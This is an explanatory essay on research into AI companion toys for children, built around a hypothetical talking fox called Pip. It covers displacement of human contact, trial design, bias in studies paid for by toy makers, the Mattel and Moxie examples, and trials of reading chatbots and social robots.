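ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* reports on a 2026 article by Thao Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University, who use the term "relational displacement" for when adolescents talk to AI instead of people. Young people who met with the researchers gave examples such as asking a chatbot for reassurance after an argument with a partner, or for homework help instead of asking a classmate. Ha and colleagues argue that teenagers who avoid difficult conversations miss the practice they need for later relationships.

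The article is an argument based on young people's accounts and existing surveys. Despite its headline, it doesn't measure how much contact anyone lost. In one of the surveys, 42% of adolescents had used chatbots for friendship-related purposes. Some of them may have been asking how to make up with a friend, which could lead to more contact.

Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for a study that will follow them for 18 months and collect data from the teenagers' phones. The data should help show whether heavier AI use comes before or after a drop in contact. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a call for long-term research on the similar question of whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or AI use adds to their problems. Either study would still be correlational.

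Teenagers and parents also notice different losses. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that both groups discussed displacement at about the same rate, roughly 9%. Teenagers wrote about AI replacing friends, parents and romantic partners, while parents mostly wrote about their children talking to them less. People choose whether to post, so the 9% doesn't show how common displacement is. But the difference between the groups suggests that a researcher who asks only parents could miss a loss of contact with friends.

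### How to measure contact with people

In a time diary, a parent records what the child was doing and with whom, in 15-minute blocks, on a few randomly chosen days. The diary should also record who else was free, so that researchers can distinguish an hour with Pip that replaced time with a willing grandparent from one when the child would otherwise have been alone. Diaries miss the kind of loss Sosa found, where people stay in the room but talk less. Parents also know whether their child has the toy, and that may influence what they write.

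Researchers can ask older children what they would have done without the AI. In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, Figueroa (2026) asked this of a 15-year-old boy who had been discussing health symptoms with a chatbot, and he said, "I probably would have asked my mom." One boy's guess proves little, but several hundred such answers, collected soon after the conversations, would give a rough idea of what the chatbot was replacing.

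A wearable speech recorder doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Conversational turns between adults and children are also worth counting. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* cites a study of 275 families with young children, in which adult–child conversation was closely associated with the children's language ability. That study recorded more than a full day each month for six months, so an unusual day would affect the results less than if it had recorded only one.

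The recorder's software might mistake Pip's voice for a parent's. Brushe and colleagues cite agreement with human listeners of 81% for adult words but only 71% for electronic noise. If the software counted Pip's speech as an adult's, a child who had stopped talking to her parents could appear to be talking with adults more than before. Researchers could compare the recording with Pip's log of when it spoke, and have people listen to a sample. They would also need to check the software with five- and six-year-olds, since the children in these recorder studies were no older than four.

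The software counts turns with adults, so researchers need another measure of time with friends. At school, they could privately ask every child in the class to name the classmates they played with that day, then count how often others named the child with Pip. Classmates have no reason to favor the toy. But they see the child only during the school day, and Pip may mainly affect whether the child invites anyone home. Teenagers can nominate a close friend to answer the same questions about time spent together.

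### Setting the largest acceptable loss

Pip's maker should register vocabulary and human contact as joint primary outcomes. Pip then passes only if vocabulary improves and contact with people doesn't fall by more than an amount set in advance. The whole confidence interval has to stay within that limit, as in the test of whether Pip is as good as a parent reading aloud.

Suppose an independent panel allows a loss of 10%. For children like those in Brushe and colleagues' study at age 3, that is about 73 turns a day. Three possible results would lead to these conclusions:

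| Change in daily turns with people (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −20 (−95 to 55) | Fails, because the true loss could be more than 73 |
| −20 (−60 to 20) | Passes |
| −45 (−65 to −25) | Passes, but there is a clear loss that the maker should disclose |

A trial has to be fairly large to pass this test. Daily turns vary widely between children, with a standard deviation of 404, so a loss of 73 is an effect size of only 0.18. If Pip displaced nothing, the maker would need about 480 children in each group for an 80% chance of passing, by the earlier formula. If the panel allowed only a 5% loss, the maker would need about 1,900 per group. Recording each child on several days, before and during the trial, would reduce these numbers.

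The maker doesn't have to correct for testing two outcomes, since Pip must pass both. But if Pip has an 80% chance of passing each, and the two are independent, its chance of passing both is only 64%.

The 10% limit is invented, and nobody knows how much conversation a child can lose before it matters. The amount could well be smaller for a child who has few conversations to begin with. People who don't profit from the toy should choose the limit and publish their reasons. They should also decide beforehand which groups of children to examine separately, because a loss among sociable children and a gain among isolated ones could cancel out in an average.

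### Children with nobody to talk to

The case for companions is strongest for children who would otherwise have no conversation. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) points out that parents who work several jobs, or who lack child care, can't always give the attention that experts recommend. One young person in *What Parents Can See* described an AI as a close friend, "since making friends here has been hard". Ha and colleagues accept that AI may help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ and have little other support. If such a child still talks with people as much as before, Pip could be a poor conversation partner and still leave her better off. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*, lists reduced loneliness as a possible benefit of AI and the displacement of human connection as a possible risk.

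Opponents of AI toys reply that a child's time alone is valuable too. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published advice from 78 organizations and 80 experts against buying the toys, partly because they can displace child-led play. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) applies the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A child alone with an ordinary plush fox has to invent both sides of the conversation. Fairplay also argues that AI toys smooth over conflict, so a lonely child who gets used to one may find other children harder to deal with.

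Adults can also change how much company a child has. In Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), Dana Suskind worries that a childhood spent with attentive people could become a luxury good, while poorer families rely on cheaper AI. If a town bought AI companions instead of funding an after-school club, the companions would replace time with people, but a trial in families' homes would not detect it.

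These replies are persuasive against using lonely children to justify selling companions to everyone, but weaker against giving one to a particular child who has no club to go to. There is little direct evidence for either side. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in their review *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, conclude that AI is more likely to support development when sessions are short and goal-directed and an adult helps guide them. They think it is more likely to replace people when children use it unsupervised for companionship, which is how an isolated child would probably use it. But much of their evidence comes from older children and other technologies.

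A maker that relies on the lonely-child argument could test it by recruiting children with few playmates and little adult company. Some would get Pip, some would carry on as usual, and some would get a weekly playgroup or a regular call with a relative. If, after three months, the children with Pip were less lonely than those who carried on as usual, and saw people no less often, the maker would have good evidence that Pip helps isolated children. Comparing Pip with the playgroup and the calls would show whether the same money could have bought the children more company.

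## How much should research paid for by the maker count?

Public money for toy trials is scarce, so Pip's maker will probably have to pay for its own. It also has the most to gain from a good result. In education research, evaluations that a program's maker runs or pays for tend to report larger benefits than independent ones. Researchers have measured this difference and call it the developer effect.

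### The developer effect

The main evidence is *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), which used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse. The Hechinger Report, covering a 2019 draft, counted roughly 170 studies of reading and mathematics programs going back to 1984. Of these, 96 were independent and 73 had a tie to the developer. Wolf and colleagues classed a study as a developer study if the program's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part, or if the developer hired an outside researcher to carry it out.

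In the draft, developer studies reported benefits 70% larger on average than independent studies. That difference might not reflect bias if the developers who pay for trials have better programs, so Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same program. Among the 18 programs in the draft with both kinds of study, the developers' own studies tended to report gains 80% larger. The final analysis puts the ratio within the same program at 1.7, so if independent studies of a reading program averaged an effect size of 0.10, the developer's studies would average about 0.17. The researchers also accounted for pupils' ages, study size and program type, since tutoring, for example, tends to produce larger gains than a whole-class curriculum.

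Better programs are an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the comparison was between studies of the same programs. But it covered only 18 programs, and other innocent explanations remain. For example, a developer's staff might visit the trial schools every week, so that pupils there really do learn more, but most customers wouldn't get that benefit. Wolf also found that researchers didn't always disclose developer funding, and she often had to contact them to ask. Any developer study she mistook for an independent one would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. All these programs were for schools, so the ratio for talking toys could be quite different.

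Suppose Pip's maker paid for the school trial that found an effect of 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.76. Dividing 0.4 by 1.7 gives 0.24, which is 0.16 lower. Moving the whole interval down by 0.16 makes it run from −0.12 to 0.60, so the trial no longer shows a clear gain. This is only a rough check, since 1.7 is an average and a careful trial may need no adjustment. But a modest bias could easily be the reason a result only just excludes zero.

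### How funding can shift a result without fraud

Wolf told The Hechinger Report that some developers probably commit fraud, but that most believe in their products and want a study that "puts the best face forward". They can get such a study by making decisions that seem reasonable at the time.

A company that funds a trial of its own product can choose not to publish disappointing results, while a government or foundation usually expects a report even if the results are disappointing. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold poor results more often than independent researchers do. Wolf suspects that developers "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

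Leaving failed trials unpublished can make a product look much more effective than it is. Suppose Pip's true effect on vocabulary is 0.1, and its maker runs many trials with 60 children in each group but publishes only those with a significant gain. About one trial in 13 would be published, because an effect has to reach about 0.36 to be significant in a trial that small. The published trials would report an average effect of about 0.44, more than four times the true effect, even if no one falsified any data. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* summarizes Cheung and Slavin's review of 645 studies, which fits this pattern. Effects were roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents.

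The maker also decides which children to count. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, described a study that dropped struggling students from the treatment group if they didn't finish the program, but kept the low scorers in the comparison group. Pip's maker could do the same by analyzing only "active users". Suppose both groups of 60 average 50 points on the vocabulary test, so Pip has no effect. In the Pip group, 12 children lost interest and average 42, while the other 48 average 52. Leaving out the 12 creates an apparent gain of two points, or an effect size of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10.

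The maker can also choose a comparison that is easy to beat or write a test around the words that Pip teaches. It can do either openly. The Flourish paper, for example, states that its comparison group was a waitlist.

A company can advertise even a sound trial misleadingly. Suppose Pip helped six-year-olds but not five-year-olds, and children who had it played slightly less with others. The researchers might report all three results, but the company could still print only "proven to build vocabulary" on the box, which peer reviewers don't check.

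### Mattel's research on dolls

Mattel, which makes Barbie, has paid for research on doll play at Cardiff University since 2020. The claims made for the dolls are much like those that makers of AI companions advertise, and anyone can compare the papers with the marketing.

In *Exploring the Benefits of Doll Play Through Neuroscience* (2020), Hashmi, Vanderwert and colleagues used caps with light sensors to track blood oxygen in the brains of 42 children aged 4 to 8. The children played with Barbie sets and creative tablet games in four-minute blocks, sometimes alone and sometimes with an experimenter. The researchers got full data from 33 children. When children played alone, a region associated with thinking about other people was more active with the dolls than with the tablet (p = 0.024). When they played with the experimenter, the toy made no significant difference. The toy also made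 no significant difference in two other areas, which are associated with self-control and reward.

Hashmi and colleagues did not test whether the children became more empathetic. They acknowledge that they couldn't directly assess whether the brain activity reflected practice of social skills, and they leave it to future research to test whether those skills improve. They also disclose that Mattel and a partner company, Oxy Insight, funded the equipment and some of the staff and joined early discussions of the design. Neither company had the final say on the design or a direct role in collecting or analyzing the data.

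Those are fairly good arrangements for company-funded research, but they didn't stop the marketing from going well beyond the results. On the day the paper came out, Mattel issued a press release titled *New Study Shows Playing With Dolls Allows Children to Develop Empathy* (2020), which describes an outcome the researchers hadn't measured. In it, Sarah Gerson, who led the research, also went further than the paper, saying the result shows that doll play helps children rehearse social skills. Mattel had a commercial reason to emphasize such benefits. In a survey it commissioned, 74% of parents said they would be more likely to encourage play with a toy if they knew it was proven to help with skills like empathy.

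Mattel's *The Benefits of Doll Play According to Neuroscience*, a page on the company's online shop, states that the key findings "apply to all children, regardless of gender or ethnicity". The researchers compared boys with girls but not ethnic groups, and all the children came from one part of Britain. Mattel also links role play with dolls to "positive long-lasting effects", although each child in the brain study attended only one session of about an hour. Mattel discloses near the bottom of the page that Barbie commissioned the study.

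Mattel announced findings from the second year of the research, about what children say as they play, in *Doll Play Prompts Children to Talk About Others' Thoughts and Emotions* (2022). A third study included children with autistic traits. Mattel described this one more carefully, with an executive saying in Cardiff University's announcement that children's playtime with Barbie "may benefit their development".

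In a later randomized trial, *Doll play improves false belief reasoning*, Gerson, Keating and colleagues (2026) sent 80 children home with either three Barbie or Ken dolls or a tablet with creative games, for an average of about seven weeks. Before and after, the children heard stories in which one character buries an object and another moves it while the first is away, and had to mark where the first character would look. A child who understands false beliefs marks the original spot, despite knowing that the object has moved.

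Of the 80 children, 73 came back, and those with dolls had improved more (p = 0.026). The result corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.5, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 1. This is much stronger evidence than the brain study provided, but still weak. Each child's score was based on two false-belief questions per visit, the researchers didn't test for lasting effects, and children who played more with their dolls didn't improve significantly more. Tablet play might also have held the other group back, though Gerson and colleagues consider this unlikely.

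The trial supports a claim that doll play improved performance on a false-belief task compared with tablet games. Cardiff University's *Playing with dolls improves understanding of others* (2026) goes further, claiming that Barbie dolls can help children reach key milestones in developing empathy. *The Effect of Pretend Play on Children's Social Competence* (2026) reports on a larger trial of 333 preschoolers in 15 schools, some of which ran an eight-week program of social pretend play. The program had no significant effect on children's social understanding or behavior. This trial didn't test dolls at home, and with only 15 schools it could have missed a modest benefit, but it is still a reason to want the Cardiff result repeated before anyone advertises it.

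### Embodied's research on Moxie

Moxie was a companion robot sold to help children develop social and emotional skills. Its maker, Embodied, has since closed. Embodied's *The Science Behind Moxie* describes a 2019 test in which 12 children each spent 15 minutes with the robot three times a week for six weeks. An occupational therapist on Embodied's staff observed them, and the company reported improvements.

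Embodied then recruited families with children aged 5 to 10 for a larger study. Parents filled in two established questionnaires about social skills and behavior a month before Moxie arrived, just before it arrived, and after a month with the robot. The staff therapist scored the answers, and the analysis covered 51 families. According to Embodied, 71% of the children made "some" improvement in social skills and 50% made "significant" improvement.

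Embodied used "significant" to mean a gain of five points or more, not a statistically significant one, and "some" to mean a gain of one to four points. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so the 71% presumably includes everyone who gained at least one point. Parents don't give the same answers every time, so many children would gain a point by chance. If chance alone typically moved a score by about 10 points in either direction, 48% of children would gain at least one point and 33% at least five. Embodied's figures are higher, but the difference could come from Moxie, parents' optimism, or a month of growing up.

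Embodied's study of Moxie had no comparison group. The company could have partly made up for this by using the first questionnaire to report how much the children changed in the month before Moxie arrived, and comparing that with the month after. Its summary doesn't give the earlier change.

Embodied's page does call the studies preliminary and warn that individual children may not benefit, but the company's advertising left out those cautions. Before a trade show in January 2024, Embodied announced that after one month with Moxie, "71% of children showed improvement in social skills and behavior". A parent couldn't tell from this that the figure came from 51 families, that parents had rated their own children or that a one-point improvement was enough to count. The figure for behavior was actually 69%. Some press coverage was even less cautious. The *Fortune* headline *An eerily human-like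 robot called Moxie is helping kids’ mental health* (Khan, 2022) presented the benefit as a fact.

Embodied also relied on research about other robots. It told parents on a product page, *Moxie® Robot*, that studies had shown social robots can help build empathy and social skills. Its science page mentions "over 12,500 peer-reviewed articles" in support of a similar claim but cites only five. Judging by their titles, all five are about autism, and one is a survey of what people expect from robot therapy.

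Embodied could have run a fairer test, such as a randomized trial. HealthDay (2026) reports two randomized trials of robot-assisted therapy for autistic children, with 69 and 63 participants, not many more than Embodied recruited. In the first, the therapy worked about as well as conventional treatment, though that doesn't show that Moxie would have worked at home. Embodied's own results supported a claim like "many of the 51 parents reported better social skills after a month, but we don't know whether Moxie was the reason."

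### Why company research is still worth having

Research paid for by makers shouldn't all be ignored, because makers have information that nobody else has, including how long each child talked to the toy, what it replied and which version of the language model was running. Without those logs, an outside researcher might not notice that an update halfway through a trial changed the toy's personality. Some companies may not share this data voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered several chatbot companies to provide information about how children use their chatbots.

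The other reason is that large trials are expensive and public funds are limited. It is also reasonable to expect a company that will profit from a benefit claim to pay for testing it. If company-funded trials counted for nothing, makers would have little reason to run them and would probably rely on testimonials instead.

A funder's interest doesn't make a finding false. Fang and colleagues' study, which OpenAI employees helped write, linked heavier use of ChatGPT to less contact with people, a result the company is unlikely to have wanted. Independent researchers can be biased too, because they may want to publish a striking result or prove a favorite theory. They also tend to find larger effects on tests they wrote themselves.

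Research paid for by the maker should count for more when the maker had less control over it. Embodied had its own staff design its study, score the questionnaires and write the summary. Research done this way is useful mainly for deciding whether to run a proper trial. In the Cardiff brain study, university researchers controlled the data and the paper, but Mattel controlled the advertising. Such research can count as evidence for what the paper reports, but not for a broader claim in a press release.

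### Safeguards for funded research

England's Education Endowment Foundation separates the people who deliver a program from those who judge it. The developer trains the teachers and provides the materials. The foundation commissions an independent evaluator, who assigns pupils or schools to groups and analyzes the results. The two company cases look like this beside it:

| | Cardiff brain study | Moxie's larger study | Education Endowment Foundation trial |
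|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mattel and Oxy Insight paid for equipment and some staff | Embodied ran it in-house | The foundation commissions it |
| Comparison | The same children playing with tablet games | None | Pupils or schools without the program |
| Main outcome | Brain activity during play | Parents' ratings | A measure not built around the program |
| Analysis | University researchers | An Embodied employee | An independent evaluator |

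Pip's maker could copy most of this arrangement while still paying for the study. It could give the money to a university or charity, which would choose the evaluator. The maker would supply the foxes and technical help, and the evaluator would assign the children, arrange the testing and analyze the scores. The maker should also hand over its usage logs before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could define an "active user" in whatever way made Pip look best.

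Registering every trial before it starts, including the small ones, would make it harder to relabel a failed trial as a pilot. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened a registry for this purpose in 2018. The Hechinger Report notes the practical objection that schools are complicated and researchers often have to adjust a study along the way. Researchers can still make changes if they date and explain each one, preferably before anyone has seen the scores.

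A registry only shows that results are missing, so the contract also has to give the evaluator the right to publish whatever the trial finds. The maker could have 30 days to point out factual errors or confidential technical details, but no power to block or rewrite the paper. Both safeguards are cheap, so even a small company has little excuse for leaving them out.

Other researchers should be able to check the analysis. A transcript of a child talking to a toy fox may contain her name, her school and details of her parents' arguments, so the evaluator could release test scores without names and keep the transcripts on a secure system for approved researchers. Hashmi and colleagues promised to make their raw data available, which would at least let others rerun the analysis.

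The maker should disclose its funding right beside the claim, because the information easily gets lost. Cardiff University's 2026 announcement names Barbie but leaves out who funded the trial. Some copies of the researchers' article for the public include a note that Gerson received funding for the project, but the note is missing from the copy on a Welsh news site, *Dolls beat screens for building children's social skills, study finds* (Gerson, Vanderwert and Hashmi, 2026). Pip's box could read, "In a trial we paid for, pupils at one school who had Pip for 12 weeks did better on a vocabulary test." Disclosure doesn't remove any bias, but it gives parents a reason to look for a second study.

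That second study should come from a team with no ties to the maker. Straight Talk on Evidence describes CRISS, a reading program that had favorable results in an earlier study. The Education Department's research arm funded a much larger trial that randomly assigned 38 schools with 2,338 fifth-graders. The developer trained and supported the teachers all year, so it couldn't easily blame a poor result on bad teaching. But the researchers used an established reading test independent of CRISS and found no significant effect on comprehension. A replication of Pip's trial could divide the work the same way, with the maker helping families use the fox properly but having no part in measuring what the children learned.

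## What do the studies with children show so far?

Researchers have been testing social robots and other talking machines with children for about two decades, but few of their studies resemble the trial that Pip's maker would need. The best studies test devices that read stories aloud, so they are relevant to claims about learning. Studies of social and emotional outcomes are more numerous but weaker, and researchers have only begun to observe children playing with the toys now in shops.

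### A smart speaker reads a picture book

The clearest experiment took place in 2019, before large language models reached children's products. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a picture book from a Google Home Mini smart speaker or from an adult. With each reader, some children only listened, while others also answered nine questions during the story, such as what the bears had broken, and heard feedback on their answers. Reading specialists call this dialogic reading, and they have good evidence that it helps when parents and teachers do it.

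The adult followed the same script as the speaker. Each child had one reading of about 15 minutes and then took a test on the story, written by the researchers. The last column below gives the share of five-second stretches in which the child said something about the story.

| Reader | Questions? | Children | Average score out of 23 | Talk about the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Yes | 33 | 11.6 | 13% |
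| Smart speaker | No | 27 | 8.7 | 3% |
| Adult | Yes | 31 | 11.2 | 18% |
| Adult | No | 26 | 9.9 | 9% |

After adjustment for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants, the children who answered questions scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who only listened. The questions helped whether the speaker or the adult asked them, adding 2.9 points with the speaker and 1.3 with the adult, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.35). The speaker also made friendly small talk before the story, such as telling a child who liked red that red was its favorite color too. The small talk alone doesn't seem to have helped learning much, since the children whose speaker chatted and then read without asking questions had the lowest scores.

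Xu and colleagues conclude that the speaker can replicate the benefits of an adult partner, which overstates their evidence a little. Across both ways of reading, children with the speaker scored 0.14 standard deviations lower than children with the adult, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.10. The speaker may be as good as the adult, but the trial was too small to rule out that it is meaningfully worse.

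The adult experimenter was also an unusually limited partner. If a child started a conversation, the experimenter said "okay" or gave a short answer and moved on, whereas a parent might have talked about the family's own boat trip. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the device with skilled and unskilled adults who can speak freely.

Children talked less with the speaker, about the story and about other things. The researchers treat off-topic remarks, such as wanting a snack, as a sign of distraction, and children who made more of them scored slightly lower. That interpretation is reasonable in a 15-minute test of one book. At home, though, a remark about a snack can start a conversation with a parent, and a device that keeps children on task would prevent some of those conversations.

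The children came from middle-class communities, and their median vocabulary score was at the 83rd percentile for their age. The trial therefore can't show much about children who hear few stories at home, the group such a device is supposed to help most.

### Newer trials of reading partners

A trial in Beijing partly filled that gap. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used the same four-group design with 148 children from less well-off families, whose average age was just under six. A chatbot or a person read to them, with or without dialogic techniques. The chatbot's support was comparable to the person's and improved both story comprehension and word learning.

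However, the chatbot's effect on comprehension depended on children's existing language skills, and those with higher skills benefited. This weakens the argument that talking devices will help children who have fallen behind. A child has to follow the question and give an answer that the chatbot can process, and a child with weak language skills may be unable to do either. Cheng and colleagues did not find the same pattern for age or reading ability, so parents could not tell from a label such as "ages 5 and up" whether their child is likely to benefit.

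*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports a trial with technology closer to current companions. The 67 children, aged 5 to 8, were learning English as a foreign language. One group read an interactive e-book with a chatbot, based on a large language model, that asked questions and gave help. The other group read with a parent. The chatbot group did better on reading comprehension and about as well on vocabulary and retelling the story, on both an immediate and a later test.

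The chatbot's advantage over parents is impressive, but the comparison was with ordinary shared reading. The parents may not have asked many questions, and some may not have been confident in English. A parent with a printed list of the chatbot's questions might have done just as well, and only the Beijing and smart-speaker designs can separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the machine. With roughly 33 children in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so "about as well" on vocabulary doesn't rule out a sizable difference in either direction.

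The children looked at the book more when they read with the chatbot, but they showed more feeling and talked more about the story when they read with their parents. In two trials so far, children have said less about a story to a machine than to a person, although their comprehension was no worse with the machine.

Two other trials compared several kinds of reader. Wang, Law and Yeung (2025), in *Let robots tell stories*, randomly assigned 81 children with an average age of five and a half to hear stories from a robot called Joey, a tablet or a human instructor. The children with the robot understood the stories better than those with the tablet and paid more attention than either other group, but their expressive vocabulary was no better. *Chatbot versus preservice teacher led reading in primary schools* reports that, among 127 Chinese primary pupils, those who read with a chatbot matched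 those who read with a trainee teacher on overall comprehension and did better on questions that required inference.

Makers advertise vocabulary gains more often than any other benefit, but the results are mixed. The Beijing children learned words from the chatbot, the English learners did about as well as with a parent, and the children who listened to Joey gained no advantage. None of these results shows that a device builds children's general vocabulary over months of use.

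### Four weeks with a robot and a parent

Most reading trials are too short to show whether a gain lasts. In a longer trial, published in October 2026 as *We are stronger together*, Zeng, Geng and colleagues randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners, with an average age of just over five, to four kinds of reading with mathematical storybooks. A parent led dialogic reading in one group, a robot led it in another, and a parent and robot led it together in a third. In the comparison group, parents read the books without being given prompts. The program lasted four weeks, and the researchers tested the children before it, straight after it and again later.

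Children who had both the parent and the robot gained the most in mathematical language (words such as "more" and "half"). They also improved in numeracy, and both gains lasted until the later test. The robot alone produced a smaller gain in mathematical language and none in numeracy. The books taught numeracy less directly, so it is the more demanding outcome and comes closer to transfer. But the robot-only group had about 50 children, and the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.55.

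The best result came when the parent and robot read together, but a research assistant was secretly operating the robot by remote control. Researchers often do this to test an idea before the technology is ready, but here part of the gain came from a person who knew when to speak. A product would have to time its speech by itself, and the Cambridge researchers found that the toys families can buy do this poorly.

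The trial suggests that a device could do more good by joining in a parent's reading than by taking it over. Pip's maker could test a fox that prompts the parent to ask the next question, which would also reduce the risk of displacement.

### Is a reading partner a companion?

Most of these devices, such as smart speakers with a reading script, read a particular book, ask questions about it and stop, so they are tutors for one narrow task rather than companions.

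If Pip had a reading mode, its maker could reasonably cite these trials to write that "research suggests children understand stories better when they answer questions about them." The trials wouldn't support a claim that having Pip as a friend helps a child learn, because none of them tested the friendship separately.

In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a companion in conditions closer to those in which families use one. ELLA is a social robot that runs on a large language model, tells interactive stories and practices words that parents choose. Ten preschoolers had it at home for eight days. The researchers wanted to learn how to design such a robot and how children engage with it. Their study is a sensible early step, but it can't support a claim that ELLA improves children's language.

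In another home study, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), children often gave the robot richer and more elaborate answers than they gave their parents. This is the opposite of the result in the reading trials, perhaps because the robot asked about the child's own day or activities instead of a book. A maker could present these answers as a gain in expression, but the researchers cautioned that if children come to prefer telling a robot about their day, they may tell their parents less. They also designed the activities to involve parents, and staff checked the conversations every night. A family that buys a toy from a shop can't count on either.

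### Social robots and social skills

The largest body of evidence on social and emotional claims is about robots. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) combined 166 effect sizes from 66 studies with 3,468 participants aged up to 18. Each study compared children who used a social robot with children who did not. The average effect was 0.322, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.157 to 0.486. Taken at face value, this average means that the typical child with a robot did better than about 63% of the comparison group.

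Makers of companions will want to quote that figure, but it mixes robots that act as tutors, classroom helpers and friends. The results by role are more informative:

| Robot's role | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, peer or partner | 70 | 0.317 | −0.019 to 0.654 |
| The same role, typically developing children | 28 | 0.066 | −0.573 to 0.706 |
| The same role, children with special needs | 42 | 0.454 | 0.180 to 0.727 |
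| Tutor | 62 | 0.435 | 0.227 to 0.644 |
| Teaching assistant | 6 | 0.834 | 0.609 to 1.058 |
| Teacher | 13 | 0.001 | −0.209 to 0.211 |
| Learner whom the child teaches | 12 | −0.121 | −0.657 to 0.416 |
| Changes role as needed | 3 | 1.048 | 0.522 to 1.574 |

The companion role has almost the same average as robots overall, and its interval only just includes zero. This is weak evidence of a benefit, not evidence that companions don't work. Chance could explain the gap between tutors (0.435) and companions (0.317), so we can't conclude from it that tutors work better.

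For typically developing children, who are most of the market for talking toys, the average effect is 0.066. The interval around it runs from serious harm to large benefit, so the studies don't establish whether companions help these children. The result is more clearly positive for children with special needs, such as autistic children. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the studies don't show that companions work only for children with special needs.

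Zhang and colleagues also divided the outcomes into six areas, and robots in the companion role had significant positive effects in three of them. One was social skill, where 28 effect sizes averaged 0.617. That is the best evidence in the review for a companion's social benefit. But some of the studies measured social skill by behavior such as taking turns, cooperating or trusting the robot. A child who trusts a robot more may not get on better with other children, so a maker would have to check which kinds of behavior went into the average.

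### How far to trust the average

The studies' results vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report an I² of 90.7, which means that about 91% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.322, more than a third of them are below zero. The average is therefore not much use to a parent considering a particular robot.

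Study quality is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues rated 27 of the 66 studies at high risk of bias in how they assigned children to groups. They still call the quality generally acceptable, but they had relaxed the usual criteria to suit educational research. Normally, a study gets a good rating for allocation concealment only if the people enrolling children couldn't know or influence which group the next child would join. Here, a study could get that rating because the groups looked similar at the start, but a teacher could still have steered the most sociable children toward the robot.

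The rules on blinding were lenient too. If a study didn't report blinding the children or staff, the reviewers generally rated the risk as unclear instead of high. They could also rate a study as low risk for biased measurement if it used a standard questionnaire, even if children filled it in knowing they had just played with a robot. Studies can't prevent children from knowing this, but it can still bias their answers.

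The reviewers did not separate randomized trials from quasi-experiments, so readers can't tell whether the average effect holds in the stronger, randomized designs. In research on educational apps, effects were smaller in randomized trials, and the same could well be true here. Zhang and colleagues note that a more advanced method would better account for studies that contributed several effect sizes. Without it, the intervals may be too narrow. The reviewers found no clear sign that researchers had left disappointing studies unpublished, but couldn't rule it out.

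Many of the studies lasted a single session. The review's longest category starts at only 90 minutes of interaction, which a child with a new toy could reach in a weekend. Effects were largest in that category (0.682) but about zero for 40 to 90 minutes, and the overall differences between the categories weren't significant, so these results don't establish that benefits grow with time. One study that the review describes compared a robot with other therapies for autistic children. The children enjoyed the robot at first, but took part less and behaved more negatively as the weeks went on.

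Only 13 of the 166 effect sizes come from robots that use generative AI, the technology in current companions. Their average was 0.474, with an interval from 0.127 to 0.822. That is higher than the average of 0.307 for conventional robots, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.40). For social skill, the generative AI robots averaged 1.334, while robots in the learner role averaged −1.881, which would be a very large harm. Each of these two averages is based on only two effect sizes, so neither deserves much weight.

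An earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies with children up to age 8 found an average effect of 0.651, about twice what Zhang and colleagues found. They suggest that their wider range of ages and outcomes may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a maker that still quotes the older figure is choosing the more favorable of the two estimates.

### Comfort in hospital

Emotional claims have somewhat better support in one narrow setting, the time around an operation. *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety* reviews studies of robots that keep children company during this time. Four of the anxiety studies used measures or timings too different to combine with the rest, and three of those four reported significant effects. In one, children with a robot were less anxious than a comparison group before and during the procedure (p = 0.03 for each).

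*Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* reports possible benefits for children, caregivers and staff from LOVOT, a companion robot in the full sense. But the study was observational and had a low response rate, and the paper calls for controlled trials before anyone draws conclusions about cause. Hospitals also differ from homes. A frightened child in a hospital needs distraction, even an hour of relief is worth having, and staff are nearby if the robot fails. Benefits in that setting don't show that a toy makes a healthy child less lonely at home over a school term.

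### What the Cambridge researchers saw

The most direct evidence on a current toy comes from a year-long project at the University of Cambridge, which released its first report in March 2026. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the team filmed 14 children at London children's centers as they played with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio. They then interviewed each child, using a drawing activity, and a parent. They also surveyed early years workers and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. A children's poverty charity commissioned the work and two foundations paid for it, so the research did not depend on money from Curio.

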